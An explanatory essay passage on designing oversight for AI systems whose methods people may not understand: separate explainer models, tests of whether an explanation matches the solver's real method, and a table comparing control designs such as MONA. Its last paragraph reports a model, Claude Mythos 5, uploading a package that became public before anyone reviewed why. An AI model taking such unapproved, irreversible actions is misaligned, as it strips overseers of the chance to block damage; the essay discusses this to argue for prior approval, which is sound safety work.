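Explanations can be valuable even when a result is certain. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to find solutions that physicists can no longer understand. He calls this unacceptable because understanding is the whole goal of physics. He thinks tools, possibly AI tools, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

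Developers can get an explanation without rewarding the solver for using a familiar method if they reward a separate model for explaining. Suppose a familiar method is right 70% of the time and scores 0.27 for clarity, while a strange one is right 80% of the time and scores 0.15. A single model rewarded for both accuracy and clarity gets 0.97 from the familiar method and 0.95 from the strange one, so it learns the less accurate method. If the solver is rewarded only for being right, it keeps the more accurate method, and the second model explains that method as clearly as it can. Kim and Lee's translator, which rewrote solutions to make them easy to check, worked this way with almost no loss of accuracy.

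An explanation can be clear but false. In the earlier example of the 64-player knockout tournament, an explainer might claim that the solver counted eliminated players when it actually added up the matches in each round. A tester could change the number of players to 61, which makes adding up the rounds harder but leaves counting eliminations just as easy. If the solver then slows down or makes mistakes, it probably isn't using the method in the explanation.

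Researchers can also test explanations on people, as they did when they used puzzles to teach AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters. Newsroom America reports that the players' comments suggested some explicit understanding of the ideas, but that it was hard to tell how complete this understanding was.

| Design | Can the system learn a method its judges would reject? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One model, rewarded for results and for clarity | Only if the method's results are good enough to outweigh the lost clarity | Gives up some better methods |
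| Solver rewarded for results, separate explainer | Yes | The explanation may describe another method |
| MONA | No | Limited by what the overseer can foresee |
| Graepel's record and judge | Yes, if the evidence satisfies the judge | A mistaken judge certifies mistakes |
| Rewards for results, with some actions blocked | Yes, apart from the blocked actions | Nobody can list every harmful action in advance |

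The separate explainer looks like the best of these options for a proof. Lean has already verified the theorem, so a poor explanation only wastes time, and mathematicians can ask for another. The Riemann proof shrank to less than a two-hundredth of its original length within days of its release.

On a live computer network, the explanation would come too late. The package Claude Mythos 5 uploaded was already public by the time anyone had read why it did so. Where a single step can do damage, someone has to approve or block it before the system acts, even if that sometimes means rejecting a good move that nobody yet understands.
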